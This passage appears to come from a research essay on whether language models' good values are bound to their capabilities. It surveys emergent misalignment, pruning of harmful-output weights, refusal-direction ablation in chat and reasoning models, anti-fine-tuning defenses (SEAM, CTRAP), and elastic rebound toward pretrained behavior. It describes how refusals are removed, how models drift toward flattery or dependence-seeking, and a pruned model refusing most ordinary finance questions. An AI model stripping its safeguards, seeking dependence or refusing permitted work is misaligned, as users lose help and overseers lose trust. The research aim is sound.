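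Reversing the change took very little training. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs, this time on secure ones. After 35 steps of a few examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The health advice mostly stopped the misalignment outside coding but had less effect on the insecure coding itself, and the model trained on it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

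### Removing the tendency to produce harm

The experiments so far used training to make good models bad and then good again. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, targeted bad conduct by editing weights instead. They estimated how much a model's harmful answers depended on each weight, then pruned the most important ones (set them to zero), sparing any that ordinary tasks also needed. They pruned about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

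The pruned models produced far less harmful content under a range of jailbreaks. Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and started the harmful reply for it. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was then 0.35 with pruning and about 0.67 without. The pruned models often answered these harmful requests with repetitive nonsense. Weights the researchers found using only one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for other types, such as hate speech. Pruning random weights of similar size did almost nothing.

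Llama kept most of its other abilities. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and it could still explain why a request was harmful nearly as well as before (4.2 on a five-point scale, down from 4.6). But it classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, and refused 70% of ordinary questions about personal finance, a type it had almost always answered before.

Orgad and colleagues then trained pruned and unpruned models on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers with no harmful intent, and measured harmfulness without any jailbreak:

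| Model | Unpruned, after ordinary training | Pruned, after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

In Llama, the effect of pruning largely survived further training with a different aim. The effect was weaker in the Qwen models, and in the larger one pruning reduced harmfulness by only about a third. But training on thirty harmful examples largely restored all three models' ability to produce harmful content, though some of the restored answers had the form of a harmful reply without usable detail. The same edit can therefore last through ordinary training and still be quickly reversed by someone trying to undo it. This is a small-scale example of the difference between preservation and resistance to removal, although what lasted here was the absence of a behavior. Training on ordinary instructions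 does little to reteach a model to write malware, whereas a value may have to last through training that pushes against it.

### Bad conduct comes off too

The pruning result shows that a model's production of harmful content is also easy to remove. This counts against the argument, sometimes made by critics, that good conduct is a coating over something worse because it comes off easily. By the same reasoning, harmful conduct would be a coating too, and the argument gives no way to decide which of the two is the real model. Easy removal in both directions suggests that neither kind of conduct is bound to general skill. It gives no reason to think that bad conduct is a model's natural state.

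The symmetry has limits. Orgad and colleagues mostly removed the ability to write harmful answers on request, which is closer to a skill than to a wish to do harm. When they pruned models this way and then trained them on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally. Complying with harmful requests and behaving badly unasked seem to be separate problems.

Safety training also seems to have made harmful content easier to remove. When Orgad and colleagues allowed pruning to lower trivia scores by up to five points, it reduced harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48% in its base model. They also tested OLMo-3 at successive stages of post-training, with refusals disabled. With a ten-point allowance, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer better answers over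 worse ones. So the later training apparently reorganized something in the model besides its refusals. Orgad and colleagues caution that it would take a controlled experiment to separate the effect of safety training from that of more training in general.

When researchers used the same method to remove factual knowledge, harmfulness fell roughly in proportion, which suggests that the two rely on many of the same mechanisms. The separability of harmful content is therefore a real finding about these models, and it gives critics some support. Developers first trained a complete skill and then trained rules about its use, which produced a model whose harmful uses of the skill are easier to remove separately from the rest.

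### A choice among characters

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by the characters a network learns to imitate in pretraining. The text it learns from includes the words of honest engineers, swindlers and satirists, and a network that predicts text well has to be able to continue all of them. Suppose developers then train the network to write insecure code without disclosing that it is insecure. This training can make such replies more likely by making the whole character of someone who would write them more likely. That character also gives bad advice about money and has unpleasant views on humanity, so these become more likely too.

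This explanation fits the evidence fairly well. Wang and colleagues found the features with a network they had trained on pretraining data, so the later fine-tuning did not create them. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the training probably selected something the model already had. If misconduct depends on which character the model is playing, a short reminder of the other character should reverse it, and it did.

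On this account, a model's values depend on a thin selection among the characters it can produce, which favors the view that its values are separate from its competence. An actor can fence equally well as the hero or the villain. Pretraining may well have taught the network each character's values together with that character's knowledge, but that doesn't determine which character it will usually play. Millidge's claim that values come for free is then true of every character, including the villains.

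A model playing a careless adviser gives careless advice, which the actor comparison makes easy to overlook. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o did 19.5 points worse on a test of truthfulness. It may still know the right answers, in which case its capability is intact by the definition used here, but its users still get less truthful answers.

### Values tied to one another

The spread of misconduct can also be taken as evidence that a model's values are connected in some way. Training a model to hide security holes in code changed its views on violence too. If its values were separate from one another, the training would have changed only how it writes code.

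More direct tests support the same conclusion. *may research note*, a report on how the values of language models relate, trained separate copies of a small OLMo model, each on one of nine rules, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. It then measured how far each copy shifted on the other eight rules, which gives 72 pairs. Training a second model on the same rules predicted the pattern of these side effects with a rank correlation of about 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. Comparing the internal directions for each pair of rules, without any training, gave about 0.32. So the links between values are partly predictable and partly shared across models.

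*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the damaged model along an honesty direction taken from the original model raised honesty above its starting level and reduced misaligned answers to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. Increasing honesty alone therefore undid up to about half of the wider damage, unless the direction represents good behavior in general, which is hard to rule out.

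These traits are only loosely linked, however, so a model can become deceptive without also becoming cruel. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misconduct rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight kinds of misconduct, most often deception. Schreiber and Goldstein found that only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness.

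Researchers can also partly separate a narrow skill from the broad misalignment that can come with it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a failed attempt, in which varying the training schedule produced no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by stopping training early. Where training on insecure code did cause misalignment, they could stop before it began and keep an average of 93% of the skill at the narrow task. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights linked to emergent misalignment before training models on bad advice. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but misalignment spread less to other behavior.

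Links among a model's values don't tie those values to its skills. The values could all change together while the skills remain. If an outsider can shift all the values by changing one, the links even make them easier to change. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial conduct deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), though they warn that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

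Optimists can still draw some support from this. Suppose difficult programming requires honesty about one's own mistakes, so that training on it rewards that honesty. If honesty is tied to fairness and kindness, these could last as well, even though no programming task rewards them. In the toy model, one value with a positive *a* could preserve others whose own *a* is zero. But if training rewarded a little dishonesty, for example by giving full marks to a program that only appears to work, the same ties would weaken fairness and kindness too. Coupling among values makes it more important which values later training rewards, but it can't ensure that training rewards the right ones.

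### Someone chose the data

These results strengthen the objection. Anyone who claims that joint training makes good values hard to separate from competence has to explain the Llama 3.3 result, and there doesn't seem to be a good explanation.

These experiments do not by themselves show that growing capability will leave values behind, because people chose bad examples and trained the models on them. For 12 of their 13 sets of bad data, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and the shift toward misconduct was close to zero. Each comparison is a small test of whether a model's broad values survive further training that is not aimed at them, and in these cases they did. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ordinary training made unpruned models noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests. The models and data differ,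 but together the two results suggest that harmless training weakens refusals more easily than it weakens broad dispositions. However, these training runs were brief and did not make the models much more capable.

For misalignment to appear, bad examples also have to make up a substantial share of the data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. Training the ordinary GPT-4o on answers written by people, including bad ones, produced almost no misalignment as long as the model's answers stayed coherent.

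But this harm can happen without anyone intending it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are the kind a developer would miss. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Training the helpful-only GPT-4o, which already gave some dangerous answers, on harmless data written by people raised its rate of misaligned answers up to threefold, mostly within the same few areas. Flawed rewards can also supply bad examples during ordinary training. A developer who never chooses bad data may therefore still train on some, and the first signs could be inside the network, where a test of its answers would not find them.

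## What removal costs in capability, and coupling built on purpose

The argument from removal also depends on the model keeping its skill once its refusals are gone. Ordinary chat models keep nearly all of it on the tests researchers usually run, but this is less clear for models that reason at length before they answer.

### Exam scores before and after

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal works the same way in different languages. They translated harmful requests from English into 13 other languages, derived a refusal direction from the English requests alone, and removed it. Compliance rose sharply in the other languages too, and directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well.

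For Llama 3.1 8B, they also measured what the edit cost:

| Version of the model | Harmful requests refused | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 68.5 | 52.4 | 8.65 |
| Refusal direction removed | 2% | 68.0 | 52.5 | 8.71 |
| Comparison direction A removed | 100% | 65.8 | 49.6 | 9.17 |
| Comparison direction B removed | 55% | 66.0 | 32.8 | 9.21 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next token of ordinary text, so lower is better. A value of 8.65 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 8.65 equally likely tokens. The comparison directions are other candidates that the same method produced elsewhere in the network.

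Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's MMLU score by half a percentage point, or about 70 of the test's roughly 14,000 questions. These tests can detect damage, since both comparison edits lowered scores more while removing far fewer refusals.

The loss is small partly because of how the researchers chose which direction to remove. They discarded candidates whose removal changed the model's behavior too much, then chose the one that best suppressed refusals. The table therefore shows that an edit can suppress refusals with little loss of capability, but it doesn't show how much a typical edit would lose. One such edit is enough for the critics' argument, because a skill that survives it does not depend on the refusals.

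### What short tests miss

These scores cover one model and a few short tests in English. On multiple-choice exams, graders often compare the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers, so the model never has to write anything. An edit could therefore make its longer answers ramble or break off without changing the score. Some of Domingues and colleagues' models similarly became less coherent while their exam scores barely changed. A knowledge test also wouldn't detect a shift like the optimism of Fafuła's edited models.

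Small damage can also add up over a long task. Suppose an edit lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99.5%. On one-step questions, its score would fall by 0.4 percentage points, which is hard to notice. On a task that requires getting 200 steps right, its success rate would fall from about 82% to about 37%.

### Removing refusals from reasoning models

Reasoning models are a good place to look for such damage because they write out a long chain of thought before their final answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Three had learned to reason by imitating the output of a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had learned through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had also trained it to reason about safety rules before answering.

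The researchers first checked whether the chain of thought affects the decision to refuse. For each of 1,946 requests, a model wrote five chains and five answers from each chain. A grader scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. In all four models, the standard deviation of the scores was much smaller among answers from the same chain than among all answers to the same request, so the models were making some of their decisions while they reasoned. When the outcome depended on the chain, the Llama-based model often settled it in the first sentence, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. GPT-OSS reached its decisions more gradually.

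Removing a refusal direction had these effects:

| Model | Requests refused, before and after | Compliance score on the hardest requests, after | Chains left unfinished, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% → 0.4% | 0.89 | 0.3% → 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% → 3.9% | 0.71 | 1.8% → 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% → 7.5% | 0.50 | 0.5% → 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% → 3.5% | 0.52 | 2.4% → 4.1% |

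The 24 hardest requests were ones that all four models had always refused. On these, the edit worked only partly in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, so Yamaguchi and colleagues call it less reliable than the same technique in chat models.

They then tested the original and edited models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5–30% of their original value, so a model that had solved half the problems would solve between 35% and 47.5% of them after the edit. If the edit had no effect on skill, ten or more of the twelve scores would fall about 2% of the time. The real probability is somewhat higher, because scores from the same model are not independent.

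Results for GPT-OSS depend a good deal on how researchers derive the direction. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed the model's refusals while keeping its text coherent. On the hardest requests, a second version of Yamaguchi and colleagues' edit left about 40% of the model's reasoning chains unfinished, with some stuck in loops and others turning into gibberish.

### Closer coupling or a blunter edit

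Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal is partly entangled with general capability in reasoning models. If they are right, this entanglement would be some evidence for functional dependence, the sense of coupling in which a skill depends on the value. But the edit may instead have been less precise in these models and damaged things unrelated to refusal.

Wang, Wang and colleagues screened their edits for small side effects on the model's behavior. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a looser check, choosing theirs for how well it produced compliance and how often the model still finished a coherent answer. They also derived the direction used in the skill tests by averaging over whole chains of thought. Reasoning that leads to a refusal differs from reasoning that leads to an answer in many ways besides the refusal, so that average may include patterns of reasoning that the model also needs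 for mathematics. The two studies also used different tests, and a chat model might lose just as much if researchers tested it on long problems instead of MMLU.

The case for closer coupling is strongest for GPT-OSS, because it learned to reason about safety rules step by step, as it does about other problems. But at least four of the six scores for the two DeepSeek models also fell, and those models have no documented safety training of their own. Values that training built into their reasoning are therefore unlikely to explain their losses.

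A blunter edit therefore seems the more likely explanation for much of the loss, though the evidence doesn't rule out some real dependence. A fairer test would screen the edits to chat and reasoning models in the same way and give both kinds of model the same long problems. It would also remove an unrelated direction of the same size from each model, to measure the damage from editing alone.

### Separable activations, overlapping weights

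The weights behind refusals and skills may overlap heavily, even when an edit to the activations removes refusals with almost no loss of capability. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* evaluates four published methods for finding a model's "safety region", the weights responsible for safe behavior. The methods look for regions at scales from single weights to whole layers. The researchers ran them on up to ten sets of harmful requests, reasoning that if a model has a definite safety region, every set should lead to the same one.

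The researchers measured the overlap by dividing the number of components that appear in all ten regions by the number that appear in at least one. Identical regions would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, one was 0.01, and they could not get the layer method to identify a region. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region.

Even an overlap as low as 0.29 among ten regions, each containing 1% of a model's weights, means that the method found something consistent, because ten random selections of that size would have almost nothing in common. But much of what these methods find also serves ordinary requests. When the researchers removed the components that matter for harmless requests, the overlap fell further. For a method that works with neurons, which are rows or columns of weights, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16 in Llama 2, which implies that roughly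 three-quarters or more of the neurons common to all ten regions also served harmless requests.

A small example shows how a behavior can be easy to remove from the activations even if no weight belongs to it alone. Suppose a network has to carry two signals, s for its progress on a task and f for refusal, and it stores them in two activations:

h₁ = s + f and h₂ = s − f

The weights that compute h₁ and those that compute h₂ each serve both signals. If s is 5 and f is 2, the activations are 7 and 3. Setting h₁ to zero would corrupt both signals, but replacing both activations with their average, 5, erases f and leaves s unchanged. This edit removes the direction along which h₁ and h₂ differ.

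An edit to a language model can leave its skills this intact only if they don't rely on the direction the edit removes. The study of safety regions covered only weights, so it doesn't show that this is true of its models, but its results are compatible with removing safety behavior with little loss of capability.

### Models that break when someone trains them toward harm

When safety behavior can be removed with little loss of capability, developers who release a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it have a problem. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that lose their general ability when trained toward harm.

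Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, propose a method called SEAM. It relies on gradients, which give the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest. Let g_harm be the gradient for harmful examples and g_ord the gradient for ordinary ones. Someone who trains the model toward harm moves the weights a small distance η against g_harm. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on ordinary examples by

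−η (g_harm · g_ord)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the ordinary loss falls, so learning to be harmful doesn't hurt the model's skill. SEAM adds a term to safety training that pushes the gradients to point in opposite directions. The product is then negative, and each step toward harm makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Another term makes the harmful examples harder to learn, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model's skill.

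The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B by training it on harmful examples, including types of harm that SEAM had not covered. Under the strongest training in that test, the ordinary model's harmfulness score rose from 5.0 to 77.5, while its average on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell only from 51.6 to 48.9. The SEAM model's average fell from 50.9 to 26.6, close to guessing on some of the tests. Its harmfulness score was 0 because it could no longer write anything informative. Before any such training, SEAM had lowered the model's average by less than one point. It also seems to cause little trouble for users who fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, since fine-tuning on sensitive but harmless questions left its scores intact.

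In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine an older defense that tries to erase a model's harmful knowledge. In their experiments, it only delayed the harm. They think this is because the model kept its general ability to learn and could quickly relearn what it had lost. On this account, a model's capability helps make its safety behavior easy to remove, and a defense has to put that capability at risk.

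CTRAP builds in this coupling during safety training. It simulates a small harmful fine-tuning update and adjusts the weights so that a model updated that way would tend to repeat one fixed word whatever the prompt. After harmful fine-tuning, one protected model began an answer with "There are no" and then repeated "error" over and over. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the average harmfulness score after harmful fine-tuning was 4.0, compared with 25.1 without the defense and 17.5 with the best alternative. Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was nearly the same as without the defense. The safety training took 2.8 times as long, but developers need to do it only once.

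Both sets of results come from the methods' own developers and from fairly small models, and the CTRAP experiments used at most 500 harmful examples. Wang, Zhu and Wang note that most earlier defenses failed under more intensive attacks, and that attacks designed to get around SEAM need more study. In one of their tests, the SEAM model kept nearly all its skill and reached a harmfulness score of 11.7, slightly above 10, which they use elsewhere as part of their standard for a compromised model.

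Even if these defenses worked perfectly, they would not make a model's skills depend on its good behavior. They work like the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes, which ruin the notes if a thief takes them, even though the notes have value without the dye. A network can be both skilled and harmful, as the ordinary Llama 2 was after its harmful training. SEAM and CTRAP only make such a network hard to produce from a particular starting point with a particular kind of training.

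### Values a model could not work without

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting the pretraining text to connect values more deeply to competence. They hope for models that "couldn't even function without adhering to their baked-in values".

In Aydin and colleagues' scheme, a single narrator experiences all the text the model is trained on. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would begin with the narrator saying that he is reading it today. A kind grandfather would explain forestry while talking about care for the land. Simple material would come before difficult material, and the text would reflect the chosen values from the first token. They expect the narrator to tie together the model's knowledge, skills and values, which would make it harder for the model to use its skills against its values.

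If emergent misalignment occurs because a network has learned many characters and a little training can switch between them, the proposal might help by giving the network one dominant character that is harder to replace. But a model that reads *Moby Dick* through a narrator still has to predict what Captain Ahab says, so it would learn the other characters too.

It is also doubtful that learning values and skills together would make the skills depend on the values. A model could learn forestry and stewardship from the same sentence and later lose only the stewardship, just as a simple edit could suppress the maze network's pursuit of the cheese. The proposal would give a model's values and skills a shared origin, and perhaps shared components, but it includes no mechanism to make the skills fail without the values.

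Aydin and colleagues present no experiments, and they acknowledge the difficulties. Developers would have to choose the values before training starts. The resulting model might adapt poorly to other roles, which would make it less useful as a base for different products. Existing language models would have to rewrite an enormous amount of text, and the new model would get its values from theirs. The researchers also accept that early alignment may be only an additional layer of protection.

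### Why a high removal cost would not be enough

The work on self-destructive models gives critics good evidence on functional dependence. The ordinary Llama 2 kept nearly all its measured skill when it became harmful, so standard training had not made that skill depend on good behavior. SEAM's developers had to add that dependence, and when they left out the term that makes the gradients oppose each other, harmful training no longer lowered the model's scores much.

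Optimists can answer that competence doesn't depend on values in today's models because of how developers train them, and that other training might create that dependence. SEAM and CTRAP only partly support this answer, because they penalize just one kind of change. They do show that developers can alter how much capability a model loses when its safety behavior is removed, so a small loss in today's models is weak evidence about what is possible.

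But a large loss of capability from removing a value would not show that the value will survive further training either. In one case in the toy model, removing a value causes such a loss, yet further training replaces the value anyway. The link to capability does help at first, because if a model gets worse at its tasks whenever it drifts toward harm, training on those tasks will tend to push it back.

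SEAM may have some of this effect, since the product g_harm · g_ord is the same whichever examples the model trains on. When it is negative, a step of ordinary training raises the loss on harmful examples, which moves the model away from harm. In the experiment with sensitive but harmless questions, both models refused every unsafe test request before training. Afterwards the SEAM model refused 98% of them and the ordinary model 90%. This is weak evidence that SEAM helps preserve refusals, and it comes from a short training run. The gradients oppose each other near the weights where SEAM's training ends, and a long run aimed at new capabilities could move the model far from those weights. SEAM also makes the model lose skill only when it learns harmful answers like those in SEAM's training data. Later training that made the model a better salesman could make it less honest without triggering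 that loss.

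## Why training for capability might fail to preserve values

Critics claim that training for capability keeps pushing a model toward competence, and that nothing comparable pushes it toward good values or holds them in place. If so, a model could lose its values, including honesty, even if no outsider tries to remove them.

### What lowers the loss

The argument starts from the observation that developers never train a model on exactly what they intend. Labels contain mistakes, the software has bugs, and the model finds strategies that nobody considered. Capability grows anyway, because it helps with almost any task. If a team accidentally trains a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, the model will know less about weather than they hoped, but it will learn Spanish and much else. Even a model that scores well by cheating an automatic checker gets practice in planning, provided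 the checker is hard to cheat.

Mistakes in training can penalize good values. Suppose human raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones. The sincere model the developers wanted then scores a little lower than one that flatters people when flattery works. Or suppose a model has something like human empathy and spends part of each math problem considering whether solving it helps anyone. A model without such concerns would finish sooner. Critics infer that developers will often select against good values even in familiar situations, because developers don't know exactly how a model with good values would behave and so can't reliably reward that behavior.

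A small advantage can matter a lot because training repeats it so often. If the odds that a model flatters the user start at 1 to 100 and each training step raises them by 1%, then after 500 steps the odds have grown about 145-fold, and the model flatters people more often than not.

This pressure exists only where a value lowers the model's score, which corresponds to a positive k in the toy model. A model can care about its users and write a sorting program just as fast, since caring needn't take up any of its reasoning. Critics can answer that even a rare distraction lowers the score over millions of tasks. That is plausible, but the loss could also be too small to matter next to whatever reward the developers give for good behavior.

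### Errors that the world corrects

The other half of the argument is about models that can reason about their own mistakes. It develops Yudkowsky's point that feedback from the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals.

Suppose the answers to logarithm problems in a model's training data happened to almost always begin with 2. The model learned to calculate logarithms, but it also picked up a tendency to start the answer with 2. Later, while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm, it gives the natural logarithm of 50 as 2.91 instead of 3.91. The results contradict each other, or the program fails. To get the simulation working, the model looks for the error, finds the wrong logarithm and recalculates it without following that tendency.

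Now suppose that data meant to teach kindness also rewarded a little flattery, and the model comes to value both being kind and making people dependent on it. Later, it notices the desire for dependence in its own behavior. This desire doesn't make any program fail, so whether the model suppresses it depends on what else the model wants. It might equally drop the kindness or blend the two into a new trait. Nothing in the outside world shows which trait was the mistake, because the desire for dependence is a mistake only by the developers' standards.

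Working on a bridge can correct a model's bad instinct about logarithms in two ways. If the model is finished, its weights are fixed, so it can only work around the instinct for the length of that task. If developers are still training the model, the successful workaround also earns a reward, which weakens the instinct itself. A desire to make people dependent isn't corrected in either way unless somebody supplies the correction.

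The asymmetry is real but not absolute, because some bad values lead to bad results. A programmer who hides a bug from her colleagues may spend the next week dealing with the crash. Training that rewards the outcome of a long project would therefore favor reporting bugs, but only when honesty improves that outcome. A model that learned honesty this way might still hide a bug that won't surface until the project is over.

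A learner can also improve its skills without an external check. Byrnes's review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes Pope as saying that this requires the learner to be better at telling good work from bad than at producing good work. Byrnes adds that this judgment can itself improve without ground truth. Perhaps a model could refine its values in a similar way. It might notice that its rule about keeping secrets conflicts with its rule about protecting people, and look for a policy that respects both. Some optimists expect nearly any learner with competing drives to end up doing this, which would closely resemble moral philosophy.

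Reflection of this kind would make a model's values more consistent. But two people who start with different values can both become more consistent without coming closer to agreement. So this is a decent reason to expect a capable model's values to be stable, but a weaker reason to expect them to be the values its developers intended.

### How little of training concerns values

The coupling claim assumes that values and competence are trained together, and some critics object that current training hardly does this. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text of every kind, most reinforcement learning rewards correct code and mathematics, and developers separately add a little training in good behavior. These critics compare the training in good behavior to a high-school ethics class, which rarely changes how anyone lives. By contrast, a child who grows up in a Catholic home, attends a Catholic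 school and hears about the faith every day is much more likely to remain Catholic.

The upbringing takes up more of the child's time than the class, and it is also how the child learns most other things. Critics who make this comparison think the second difference matters more. A model learns to pursue a goal over hundreds of steps mainly from training on long tasks, so they expect the habits rewarded in those tasks to govern its behavior on later tasks. The narrator that Aydin and colleagues propose is meant to give a model something closer to the upbringing.

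However, it is unclear which part of training produces a model's competence. Reinforcement learning on a hard problem can only get started if the model already solves it occasionally, so much of the skill must come from pretraining, where skills and values appear in the same text. Emergent misalignment is also a problem for this argument, because if a little bad training can affect a model's behavior on many subjects, a little good training might too.

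A stronger form of the objection holds even if the reward is flawless. When a model solves a coding problem in a sealed test environment, nothing it does affects whether people stay in control of AI. A model that cares about human control and one that is indifferent to it write the same program and earn the same reward, so grading the code can't favor either. The difference would show only later, when the model manages real systems.

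Optimists can reply that a model might learn new habits to serve motives it already has, as a surgeon learns to cut people open without coming to like it. Developers would teach good values before the capability training and again afterwards, and the model would override any habit that was about to cause harm. This seems possible, but it assumes that the earlier values survive the capability training, which is the point in dispute.

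### The elasticity theory

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) gives a mathematical reason why training for capability might not preserve values. It treats training as compression. A program that predicts text can also compress it, because storing a token that it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Apart from the unit, this is the model's training loss on that token, so a lower loss means a shorter compressed text.

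In the theory, a single model of limited size compresses several data sets at once. Each data set forms a tree of possible continuations, and the model can represent each tree only down to a certain depth. When new data are added, the model must lose some accuracy on the old data.

A simple calculation shows where it gives up the most. Suppose the pretraining data contain a trillion tokens and the alignment data a billion. If predictions of the pretraining data get worse by 0.001 bits per token, the total cost is a billion bits. For the same total cost, predictions of the alignment data could get worse by a whole bit per token. Ji and colleagues derive a relation of this kind under their assumptions:

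|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the two data sets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how far the model's predictions move from each. The shift is inversely proportional to size, so in this example the model moves a thousand times further from the alignment data than from the other set. The paper calls this effect elasticity and compares it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more.

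The theorem resembles real training less than the comparison suggests. Its model learns from the pretraining, alignment and new data all at once, so the order of training has no effect, whereas developers train in stages. The theorem also assumes that the new data set is much smaller than the alignment set, but in a long run of capability training it may be much larger. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is another assumption, about how probability is distributed within each data set.

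The theory also doesn't distinguish values from skills. The mathematics problems that developers use in post-training are also few compared with the pretraining text. If only the amount of data mattered, mathematical skill that a model learned late should fade as fast as its refusals. If it doesn't, the likely reason is that later training keeps rewarding it, which is again the argument about what lowers the loss.

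### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of elasticity. One is resistance, a tendency of pretrained models to stay as they are. They fine-tuned three Llama models on one data set at a time and saved a copy after each third of the training. Then they trained the early copy to imitate the late copy's answers, and the late copy to imitate the early copy's. If models resist alignment, going back should be easier and leave a lower training loss. For the first and last copies, the losses were:

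| Fine-tuning data | Direction | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | back | 0.1666 | 0.1835 | 0.2341 |
| | forward | 0.2346 | 0.2345 | 0.2589 |
| Truthful answers | back | 0.2011 | 0.1825 | 0.2393 |
| | forward | 0.2542 | 0.2429 | 0.2898 |
| Safe answers | back | 0.2845 | 0.2464 | 0.2277 |
| | forward | 0.2883 | 0.2606 | 0.2709 |

Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighboring copies, but some gaps are tiny. The smallest is 0.0002, and the gap for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on safe answers is only about 1%. The two directions also have different target answers, so going back could give a lower loss just because the early copy's answers are more predictable.

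The other consequence is rebound: the further training has moved a model, the faster it returns toward its pretrained state. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. The good and bad examples were positive and negative film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe replies to users in the other. Models that had seen more good examples started out better, fell faster after a small number of bad ones, and ended up worse. The decline then leveled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as resistance to change near the pretrained state.

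A higher starting point might explain why a model declined faster, but not why it ended up lower. The effect was stronger in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in copies of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. If this trend continued in much larger models, it would count against the optimists' expectation that values hold as models grow. But every rebound experiment trained the model on the opposite of what it had just learned, so the results are evidence about opposing training, while the optimists' claim is mostly about training with some other aim.

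Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the same pull in ordinary training. They fine-tuned aligned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 3,000 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset, then measured how far the resulting models were from the base and aligned versions. Training on the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, left the models closer to the base version than training on examples with moderate gradients did. For Qwen, the distance from the base version was 0.14 rather than 0.18, and from the aligned version 0.25 rather than 0.17.

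This supports the idea that harmless training can pull a model back toward its pretrained state, but the cause may simply be a change in answer length. The examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, where the target answer is a few words and the aligned model would write a paragraph. Training the model to stop writing long answers may also undo some of what it learned alongside that habit. The gradients of these examples tended to point more toward the base model in parts of the last layer, but the correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41.

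### Volume on the side of values

Optimists can also use elasticity to support their view. If a model keeps what it learned from the largest data set, and people write about right and wrong throughout the pretraining text, then the values that Millidge says a model learns without separate training would be harder to remove than the refusals that developers add at the end.

This reply holds for moral judgment, and it fits OLMo-3, whose moral directions formed in pretraining. But the theory predicts that a model will keep the distribution of its pretraining data, which includes text from swindlers as well as honest engineers. The volume of that data therefore favors keeping the ability to continue both kinds of text. The base version of Llama 2 complied with most harmful requests, so returning a model to its pretrained state does not restore good behavior.

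The reply would be stronger for a model whose pretraining text mostly showed an AI behaving well, because the model would then have learned good behavior from the larger data set. Ji and colleagues mention that cleaning the pretraining data could make alignment hold better, though they consider it expensive.

### Values under no pressure

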